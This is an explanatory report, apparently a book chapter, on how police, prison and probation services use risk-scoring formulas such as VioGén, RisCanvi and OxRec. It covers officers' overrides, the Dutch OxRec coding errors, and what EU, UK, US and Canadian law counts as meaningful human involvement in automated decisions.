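In Spain's VioGén system, police officers can raise the risk level that software calculates but can't lower it. The Interior Ministry introduced the system in 2007 to protect women from violent partners and former partners. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and her circumstances. The software converts the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give her.

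Officers seldom use their power to raise the level. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that police kept the computed level in about 95% of cases. This figure doesn't prove that they defer to the software, since they might have chosen the same level without it, as the Dane County judge often did. The same officer also fills in the form, so her view of the case may already have influenced the answers.

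In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. Killings are so rare that even a good instrument will miss many of them, particularly when it places most women in the lower levels. But professionals' power to raise a risk level was meant for cases like these, and it did not help the 55 women.

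Later versions of VioGén rely less on officers to add caution. In 2019 the ministry added a separate check for signs that a case might end in a killing. In 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which dropped the "negligible" level, so "low" is now the minimum. Officers can no longer tell a woman that she faces no appreciable risk, but this change does not by itself improve the ranking of cases.

### RisCanvi: advice to a team

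Prison staff in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since about 2010. Professionals rate 43 items from a prisoner's file and interviews, usually every six months. An algorithm then estimates four risks: violent reoffending, violence in prison, self-injury and breaking the conditions of temporary leave. A team considers the ratings and the estimates before deciding.

Researchers built a statistical version of RisCanvi to test how its advice affects people's predictions. They recruited 541 residents of Catalonia online and 68 people with relevant training, including data scientists, criminology students and staff who use RisCanvi at work. Each participant read 23 facts about each of 11 prisoners, based on real records, and estimated the risk of violent reoffending. Most then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The table leaves out a later repeat with lay people and the first round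 of the experiment, in which the algorithm did unusually badly on the chosen cases.

| Participants | AUC before advice | AUC after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people who saw a probability | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Lay people who saw a risk relative to other prisoners | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Lay people who got no advice | 0.65 | – |
| People with relevant training | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Comparing people's accuracy before and after they saw the advice may overstate how much it helped. Lay people who expected advice started out less accurate than those who never got any, perhaps because they tried less hard knowing they could revise their answers. The gain over the group that got no advice was at most 0.02, from 0.65 to 0.67. The no-advice group had only 17 members, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

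The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.75 on these cases, so even the trained participants did worse with its advice than if they had simply copied it. However, they could not meet the prisoner or question what was in the file, which is how a professional is most likely to learn of an unusual fact that the algorithm misses. Prison and criminology specialists revised 37% of their estimates after seeing the advice, compared with 13% for data scientists.

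Among the prison and criminology specialists, 48% preferred a system that suggests a risk level the expert can replace, and another 38% wanted the system to offer options and leave the level to the expert. In discussions afterwards, professionals said the algorithm could help them train new staff and double-check difficult cases. Most groups wanted less automation after the experiment than before.

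Some professionals also described changing a score without recording an override. When they rated the items, they sometimes offset a high rating on one with a lower rating on another, so that the total matched their own view of the prisoner. The record then shows agreement between the professional and the algorithm, even though the professional chose the result. An agency that counts only formal overrides would miss these changes.

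In 2024, Eticas published an external audit of RisCanvi, done without the prison authorities' cooperation. Eticas concluded that the system might be neither fair nor reliable and had failed to make outcomes consistent. An outside audit has limited data, so its conclusions about accuracy are less certain than those of a full validation study. Eticas also reported that many prisoners didn't know about the system and that many staff didn't trust it or understand how it weighted the items. Staff who don't know the weights can't tell whether a fact is already in the score, so they can't easily avoid counting it twice.

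### Which override rules work best?

Agencies have tried several ways to keep the benefit of a broken leg without the cost of frequent overrides.

| Rule | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in either direction, with a recorded reason | LS/CMI | Can correct a score that is too high or too low | Officers may use it often and for facts already in the score |
| The same, with a supervisor's approval | US federal supervision | A second person checks the reason | The supervisor may share the officer's caution |
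| Upward change only | VioGén | Nobody can lower a dangerous person's level | Nobody can correct a level that is too high |
| No change, but the assessor reports the fact beside the score | Static-99R | The score keeps its published meaning | The decision-maker must work out how much the fact matters |

An upward-only rule is easiest to defend where a higher level mainly brings protection. In VioGén, a needless increase takes up police time, though it may also lead to restrictions on the man. On probation, the burden falls on the person whose level goes up, who faces more reporting and testing and has more chances to break a rule. Federal officers could lower levels but rarely did, so in practice their system was close to upward-only.

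The federal results occurred even though officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, a supervisor had to approve every request, and official policy was that overrides should be rare. A supervisor who would share the blame for a missed case has little reason to refuse an increase. Supervisors might refuse more often if the form required officers to give a fact that the instrument does not measure, along with evidence for it.

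Written reasons did allow Cohen and colleagues to discover the double counting. Their study also required the agency to have kept both the original risk level and the changed one. An agency that keeps both can tell officers how often the people whose level they raised went on to reoffend.

Some developers recommend limiting overrides to 10% of assessments, or to as little as 2% to 3%. A limit reduces the harm from uninformative changes, but it doesn't ensure that officers use their overrides on the right people. It could also lead an officer who has used up her overrides for the year to ignore a real threat.

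Cohen and colleagues advise against a complete ban on overrides, even though their results could support one. Officers who can't change the risk level may supervise low-risk people more closely than the score recommends, or adjust their answers until the instrument gives the level they want. The Catalan professionals who balanced one item against another were already adjusting answers in a similar way. An open override at least leaves a record that someone can check, whereas an altered answer hides the change and corrupts the data the agency needs to test and improve its instrument.

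## What does the law count as real human involvement?

European and British laws on automated decisions are strictest when no human is really involved, so an agency's duties can depend on what an officer or judge does with a score. *When is a decision automated?*, a legal article, describes protection in the European Union as depending on two labels, "solely automated" in data protection law and "high-risk" in the AI Act. Courts in the United States and Canada have instead considered risk assessment tools in terms of a defendant's right to a fair sentence and a prison service's duty to use accurate information.

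### Which European rules cover police, courts and probation?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. But the GDPR leaves most of criminal justice to *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. It governs the personal data that authorities use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties. Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, so the details vary.

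Police and criminal courts fall under the Directive when they do this work. A public probation service normally would too, since supervising an offender is part of carrying out a penalty. A body outside government is covered only if national law gives it public powers. Three organisations run probation in the Netherlands, one of them part of the Salvation Army. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament about the algorithms these organisations use, lists the GDPR among the rules they must follow and doesn't mention the Directive. An agency therefore must establish which law applies before it can work out its duties.

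| | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Effects covered | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| When a solely automated decision is allowed | A contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it | Only when a law authorises it |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | Human intervention |
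| Right to information about the logic of the decision | Yes | Not in the main text |

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) gives the view of the EU's data protection authorities at the time. They thought consent could never justify an automated decision under the Directive, because the authority making it has so much more power than the person affected. Their typical example of an adverse effect was tighter security or surveillance, which would include a higher prison security level or closer probation supervision. They also pointed to the Directive's preamble, which adds the rights to give one's view, get an explanation and challenge the decision.

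According to the Article 29 Working Party, human intervention counts only if the reviewer has the authority and capability to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, including anything added by the person the decision is about. Suppose Adam Reed, the invented burglary defendant, asks for a review because he was in hospital when he missed court. Court staff who follow the Public Safety Assessment's manual can't take that into account, so a review by them wouldn't count, but a review by a judge who can hear about the hospital stay and release him would.

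Louisiana's parole rule would probably fail this test because, although a statute authorises it, nobody can change the result for an individual prisoner. Kentucky's automatic releases are harder to classify, since release significantly affects the defendant but isn't an adverse effect. In practice, few defendants would challenge their own release.

### When is a score itself a decision?

If the rules covered only the final decision, a company that sells scores could always say that its customer made that decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out much of that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

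A lender refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The third condition was met because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and banks almost always refused a loan when it was low. Where a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing it is itself a decision.

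The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A judge who receives a score from a secret commercial formula is in much the same position as the bank.

Article 22 is a ban, so it applies even if the person never objects. A national law can make an exception, but it must provide safeguards, including sound statistical methods, correction of errors, protection against discrimination and a right to human intervention.

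Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score might not be a decision if its recipients gave it less weight. So whether a score's producer breaks the law can depend on how other people use the score.

### What about a probation score sent to a judge?

If a European probation service used software to calculate a reoffending score from criminal records and included it in a report to the sentencing judge, a court would probably apply the reasoning in SCHUFA. That case concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Directive has very similar wording.

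Like a credit score, a reoffending score is a probability about someone's future behaviour, so it could count as a decision. It is also automated, because software draws the facts from records. An LS/CMI score would be less clearly automated, since an officer has to interview the person and judge some of the items.

The remaining question is how strongly judges draw on the score. Dane County's judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so the PSA fell well short of determining almost every outcome. Spain's VioGén comes closer, because police rarely changed the risk level it computed.

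As the Dane County trial showed, though, agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision. The Court relied on what lenders did after receiving a low score and did not examine what they would have done without one. A probation service could measure how much its score influenced decisions by running a trial like Dane County's.

A probation officer may also come between the score and the judge. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, Dutch probation officers first form a structured professional judgement, then use a formula called OxRec as a "mirror" to check it. If so, the score doesn't determine their advice. But when an inspection found errors in the scores, the ministry said nobody could establish afterwards whether the advice would have been different had the scores been correct. Without a record of each officer's view before and after seeing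 the score, the probation service would struggle to prove that its officers work this way.

If the score plays a determining role, the service would need a law that authorises the scoring and provides the required safeguards, even if a judge passes the sentence.

### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies alongside data protection law, so a probation service may have to comply with both.

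Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether a person is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

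The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. One of its examples of a prohibited system predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Under the guidelines, an agency can't escape the ban by adding a token factor, because anything beyond the profile must make a real and substantial contribution to the assessment.

How this applies to reoffending is less obvious. A past conviction is a verifiable fact about a crime, but it isn't evidence of a new one, and a score based on age and convictions is still a profile. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, take the view that using OxRec without human intervention would be prohibited. On that reading, an AI reoffending score is lawful only with a human assessment.

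The Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, where the assessment isn't based solely on profiling. "Law enforcement authority" includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so prisons and probation services can be covered. Developers of some listed systems can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that the system does only a minor or preparatory task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an agency using one can't avoid the rules by saying that its score is only advice.

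Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

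These duties concern what overseers are able to do, so an agency could formally meet them even if its overseers accepted every score. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for a reoffending score.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out the new timetable, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change in the law to 27 July. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the extra burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised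 rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crimes solely by profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new reoffending tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for tools that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |

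Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the 2030 date. A probation service that adopts a tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. If the service updates the formula during that time, the duties might apply sooner, which gives it a reason to keep an outdated formula.

### Is a simple formula "AI"?

These rules apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. The Dutch justice inspectorate ruled in February 2026 that OxRec meets this definition but that three related tools for men convicted of sex offences (Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) do not.

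OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to estimate how strongly factors such as age and past convictions were linked to reoffending among 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The inspectorate considered this supervised machine learning because the method learned the links from cases with known outcomes. By contrast, it said people had devised the scoring rules for the other three tools.

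Bijlsma and colleagues, who work in law, computer science and psychiatry, find neither conclusion secure. The probation service and the inspectorate agree that OxRec does not keep learning while in use. But it could still count as an AI system under the Act, which says only that such a system "may" adapt after deployment, and most machine-learning systems don't.

There are two arguments for leaving OxRec out of the definition. The first is that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues think OxRec is too complex for this exception because it combines several factors. The second argument is that people chose OxRec's factors and how they fit together, so the computer only had to find the weights, whereas a neural network can discover combinations that nobody proposed. But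 naive Bayes, a method many spam filters use, also finds only weights within a fixed structure, and people routinely call it machine learning.

Excluding Static-99R from the Act is also questionable. The Act leaves out systems based on rules defined solely by humans, but this exception seems meant for simple tasks such as sorting a database, and Static-99R also draws on statistical research. If an assessor completes it on paper, though, it isn't machine-based, and the Act can't apply.

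If a European court adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the same reasoning would have the odd result of regulating only the more reliable way of scoring it. Its developers appear to have found the weights by regression, so it resembles OxRec. The Act would cover it if software added up the points, but not if a clerk did so by hand. The organisation behind the assessment requires software because people make mistakes in arithmetic.

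Bijlsma and colleagues leave the definition of AI open. A broad definition could extend the AI Act to statistics in general, with consequences for schools, banks and hospitals that legislators probably never intended. A narrow one could exclude tools that affect people's liberty, even though the Act lists reoffending predictions as high-risk. The Commission favours a broad reading in its guidelines, but these aren't binding, so the Court of Justice will have to decide. Until then, it is safer to rely on the GDPR and the Directive, because their rules on automated decisions apply to any formula, however simple.

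### The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful" involvement

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. An official's sign-off would probably not count as meaningful involvement if the official approved every score without looking at it.

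The Act became law in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Separate provisions cover police, prisons and probation when they process data for law enforcement. These provisions apply only to decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, so they do not cover a decision that only benefits someone.

The Act also relaxed the rule on significant decisions made solely by automated means. Previously, these agencies could make such decisions only if a law required or authorised it. Now they can generally do so if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. They can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

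A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A fully automated decision that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. This rule usually wouldn't apply to a formula based on age and convictions, but it would apply to one that included a psychiatric diagnosis. The new law makes it harder for an agency to pass off an automated decision as a human one, though it also gives the agency less reason to do so.

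The requirements for "meaningful" involvement are still partly unsettled. The Act sets no minimum time or level of training for the person involved, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The law enforcement guidance from the regulator (the ICO), *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, describes the old rule and is marked as under review because of the Act.

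### Loomis: a score with a warning attached

The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

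Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal treatment. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, that the score was based on groups instead of on him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

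However, the court limited how judges may use the score. They can consider it alongside other information, for example when deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. They can't use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in the sentence. They must also explain which other factors support the sentence.

The court required reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also state that COMPAS was designed to help corrections staff, not to guide sentencing.

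The distinction between considering a score and letting it determine the sentence is hard to enforce. A judge can almost always give other reasons for the sentence, and some may be facts that COMPAS has already counted, such as earlier convictions. The warnings don't specify how much less weight a judge should give the score, and the court did not say how anyone could detect a judge who had relied on it too heavily. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

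### Ewert: a duty to check the tool

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R. He argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, so nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people.

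Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this duty covers the results of assessment tools. The service had known of concerns about these tools since 2000 but had kept using them without confirming that they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. This broke the law, even though Ewert had not proved that the tools overestimated his risk.

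He lost his constitutional claims because the majority found too little evidence that the tools were arbitrary or had a discriminatory effect. The majority didn't order the service to stop using them, but the service had to carry out research or take other reasonable steps, and might have to change or drop a tool depending on the results. The court did not say how accurate a tool has to be, or how large a difference between groups would rule it out. Two judges dissented on the main point because they thought the duty covered the prison's records about a person, not the tools used to assess him.

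Human involvement could not have given the service a defence. Some of the five tools depend heavily on ratings by trained professionals, but even a careful professional can get a misleading result from a tool that doesn't work for the person being assessed.

### What does an agency have to prove?

A probation service that sends a score to a judge would need different evidence in each system.

| Legal system | What the agency or court needs to show | What remains uncertain |
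|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The score doesn't play a determining role, or a law authorises its use with safeguards | How much influence is "determining" in a criminal court |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | The tool's design allows effective oversight, and overseers have the training and authority they need | Whether simple formulas are covered |
| United Kingdom | A person is meaningfully involved, or the required safeguards are in place | How much involvement is "meaningful" |
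| Wisconsin | The report carries the warnings, and the judge gives other reasons for the sentence | How to tell whether the score determined the sentence |
| Canada's federal prisons | The service has taken reasonable steps to check that the tool works for the people it assesses | How accurate the tool must be |

Who has to produce the evidence matters as much as what it must show. Under the GDPR and the Directive, an authority must be able to show that it handles data lawfully. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to show that the judge had used the score improperly, although he couldn't see the formula or know what the judge would have done without the score. Ewert also had the burden of proof, but he only had to show that the prison service knew of a serious doubt and hadn't investigated it, which he could do from the service's own records.

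## What happens when human oversight exists only on paper, and what would make it real?

On paper, Dutch probation officers were equipped to check the score because they met the person, gathered their own information, and could depart from the score if they gave a reason. But for about seven years the software gave them the wrong score every time, and nobody corrected it until government inspectors read the code.

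The three Dutch probation organisations describe the OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) formula as a "mirror" for an officer's own judgement. The fullest account is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published in February 2026. An officer first assesses the person with a structured guide to nine areas of life, such as housing, money, friends and attitude. The officer then answers OxRec's 13 questions, and the software estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. A two-year chance of any new offence counts as low below 30%, medium from 30% and high from 50%. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, when advising prosecutors and judges and during supervision.

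### Errors in the code

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in prison and another for people who have not. From 2018 the software applied each formula to the wrong group, so it underestimated the risk for people who had been in prison and overestimated it for the others. It also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when it calculated the risk of general reoffending.

The developers found the weights by Cox regression, which leads to a formula of this form:

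chance of reoffending = 1 − S^(e^x)

Here x is the sum of the weights for a person's answers, S is the share of people with x = 0 who do not reoffend in the period, and e is about 2.718. A weight of w therefore multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. The correct drug weight, 0.571, multiplies the rate by 1.77, while the wrong one, 0.512, multiplies it by 1.67, which makes the rate about 6% too low. A drug user whose chance of reoffending should be 50% is given about 48%, which moves him from high risk to medium.

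The swapped formulas could matter more. Bram and Joost are invented drug users. Bram has just left prison, and Joost has never been detained. Suppose that their scores differ only because of the choice of formula, and that the top row shows the correct results.

| | Bram, from prison | Joost, never detained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 54% (high) | 47% (medium) |
| Formulas swapped | 47% (medium) | 54% (high) |
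| Formulas swapped and drug weight too low | 45% (medium) | 52% (high) |

The two errors work in the same direction for Bram. For Joost, the drug error partly cancels the swap, but he still ends up in the wrong category.

The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there. Because of the swap, this gave them the right formula by accident, and repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong one. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security says the probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, but does not say whether it also corrected this error.

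These errors were in the probation service's own software, not in the formula that the University of Oxford had published. Other problems arose when the developers adapted the tool for the Netherlands. They had built it from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. At the probation service's request, they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, and it greatly overestimated reoffending. They lowered everyone's score in the same way and kept the Swedish weights. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. Eleven of the 13 factors also had new definitions. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

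The Dutch version does not use individual information for two of the original factors. To avoid discrimination, it leaves out migration background and gives everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scores everyone as if they had none. An officer who knew that a man was psychotic could not enter this. The developers' own Dutch test left out the same two factors, so local programmers were not responsible for every problem.

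### Was it 21% or a quarter?

To estimate the effect, the inspectors ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the intended formula and the faulty version.

| Category from the faulty version | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category was therefore wrong for about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violence. The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead gives about a quarter of recommendations. That figure may be rounded generously, or it may count cases with at least one wrong category. The share of such cases must lie between 21% and 27%, and would be about 26% if the two kinds of error were independent.

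The calculation counts each combination once, however rare it is, so neither figure describes real recommendations. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no factor, so presumably half of the combinations include it, a far larger share than an officer would see in practice. The true share of wrong categories could be higher or lower than 21%. Multiplying 43,500 by 21% gives about 9,100 wrong categories a year, but nobody has counted the actual number.

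The 21% also includes the effect of the two missing factors, so fixing the code would not have reduced it to zero. "Correct" here means the category the intended formula would have given, not necessarily an accurate prediction of what the person did. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) blurs this distinction by reporting that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".

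### How did officers use the score?

In 2023 and 2024, the officer's final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. As in Dane County, agreement alone does not prove that officers deferred to the tool. How the service organised the work is better evidence of whether they did.

OxRec was the last step of the assessment. The software asked for the officer's final judgement as soon as it had shown the result, which it also copied into the report automatically. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. An officer who disagreed with the score also had to justify departing from it. The score can serve as a check only if the officer has already formed a judgement, and the service apparently kept no record of that earlier judgement.

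A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. But research on structured judgement suggests that professionals who rate a fixed list of factors predict about as well as formulas on average. The podcast also suggested that officers who disagreed with a risk category could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the next category, and adjust their judgement accordingly. That is sensible in principle, because 29% and 31% are almost the same risk. But in the inspectors' simulation, scores that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and scores that were too high by 6.2, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

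Officers could not see the formula's weights, and the service did not explain the tool well enough for them to judge when it was unreliable. An officer assessing a psychotic man might have raised his risk level if she had known that the formula ignored psychosis. Without knowing this, she could easily have assumed that the score already included it, because one of the 13 questions was about mental health problems in general.

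The inspectors interviewed only five officers. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, used it to decide doubtful cases, and said it left them less to think about and justify. Others said they still had to justify the whole judgement and could depart from the score. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam found that the score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' judgements of general reoffending, though the score wasn't decisive. The score had the most influence on their judgements of violent reoffending.

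The government's public Algorithm Register gives a more confident account. Its entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed four days after the inspectors' findings came out, claims that there is "always meaningful human intervention" and that research found officers working as the service intended. Officers may have followed the procedure, but doing so did not help them recognise a wrong score.

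### Can anyone trace the harm?

The ministry told parliament that nobody can establish whether the errors changed officers' advice or courts' decisions, because advice always rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. Claudia van Bruggen, the new state secretary responsible, repeated this when an MP asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors (Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*).

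The government thus cites the officer's judgement both as proof that the score was not decisive and as the reason it can't find out what effect the score had. The same problem appears in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether there were known cases of courts demonstrably punishing people too harshly because of an algorithm's estimate. Van Bruggen answered no and referred to an earlier letter in which the ministry wrote that nobody can trace such effects. The absence of known cases is therefore poor evidence that there were none.

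A decision memo for the state secretary, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that the advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention OxRec, and Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. Jessica Westerik, director of the national probation organisation Reclassering Nederland, told a television programme that she couldn't rule out early releases or longer sentences as a result of the errors, though according to DutchNews.nl she thought this very unlikely.

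The government is probably right that it can't reconstruct what would have happened in a single case, but it may be too pessimistic about estimating the errors' average effect. People with faulty scores of 29% and 31% were nearly alike, but officers saw "low" for one group and "medium" for the other. If officers judged 70% of the people at 29% to be low risk, but only 40% of those at 31%, most of that gap would be due to the label. If the service kept the answers to the 13 questions, it could also rerun old cases with the correct formula and find who was put in the wrong category. Together, these results would give a rough estimate of how many judgements the errors changed. The 97 rulings would be another place to start.

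### Can oversight make a flawed tool look safe?

The Dutch case fits the findings of Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. These policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person can step in. But experiments suggest that people are poor overseers who accept wrong advice, reject good advice, and sometimes add bias when they override the algorithm. Green concludes that the policies give the public little protection while making it seem acceptable to use tools that an agency should have rejected or repaired. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

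The legal treatment of OxRec supports his point, because a check of doubtful value helped to keep the tool lawful. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that OxRec fell outside the AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely by profiling because an officer makes the final assessment, but it also saw risks that the officer's involvement would not be meaningful. The ban took effect only in 2025, so it can't explain why the service adopted OxRec.

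Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works when tested. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm. When the Dutch service introduced OxRec, it had a validation study of the formula but no evidence that officers could recognise a wrong score.

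In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human protects the system's reputation and its makers. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

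A probation officer signs the advice but can't see how the software reached its score. If OxRec had rated a man's risk too low and he had killed someone, people would have asked why his officer thought he was safe.

In this case, the service's management received most of the criticism because the inspectors had found the cause. Without the inspection, each bad outcome might have looked like one officer's misjudgement. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security said it paused OxRec partly so that officers would not have to answer for its use.

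### Why keep a human reviewer?

Some of the best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from another software fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They evidently had other information that didn't fit the score.

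The Dutch errors were harder to notice. An officer who interviews Bram might sense that "low" is absurd for him, but she could not learn from an interview that his chance is 54% instead of 45%. People can catch a score that clashes with the facts of a case, such as one based on another man's convictions, but they are unlikely to catch a consistent error of a few points, which shows up only across many cases. The Allegheny study therefore supports human review of individual cases but does not show that such review can replace tests of the software.

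Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides spotting errors, a human may be there to explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, take responsibility or slow things down. A probation officer who never catches a wrong score can still listen to someone and explain the advice. But these tasks need different training and amounts of time, so an agency has to decide which ones it expects of its staff.

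Green argues that an agency should not rely on a reviewer it has never tested, and the OxRec case supports him. He does not argue for taking people out of decisions. Louisiana's parole rule shows what can happen without them, since no official there can correct a moderate rating that seems wrong.

### Which safeguards would have caught the faults?

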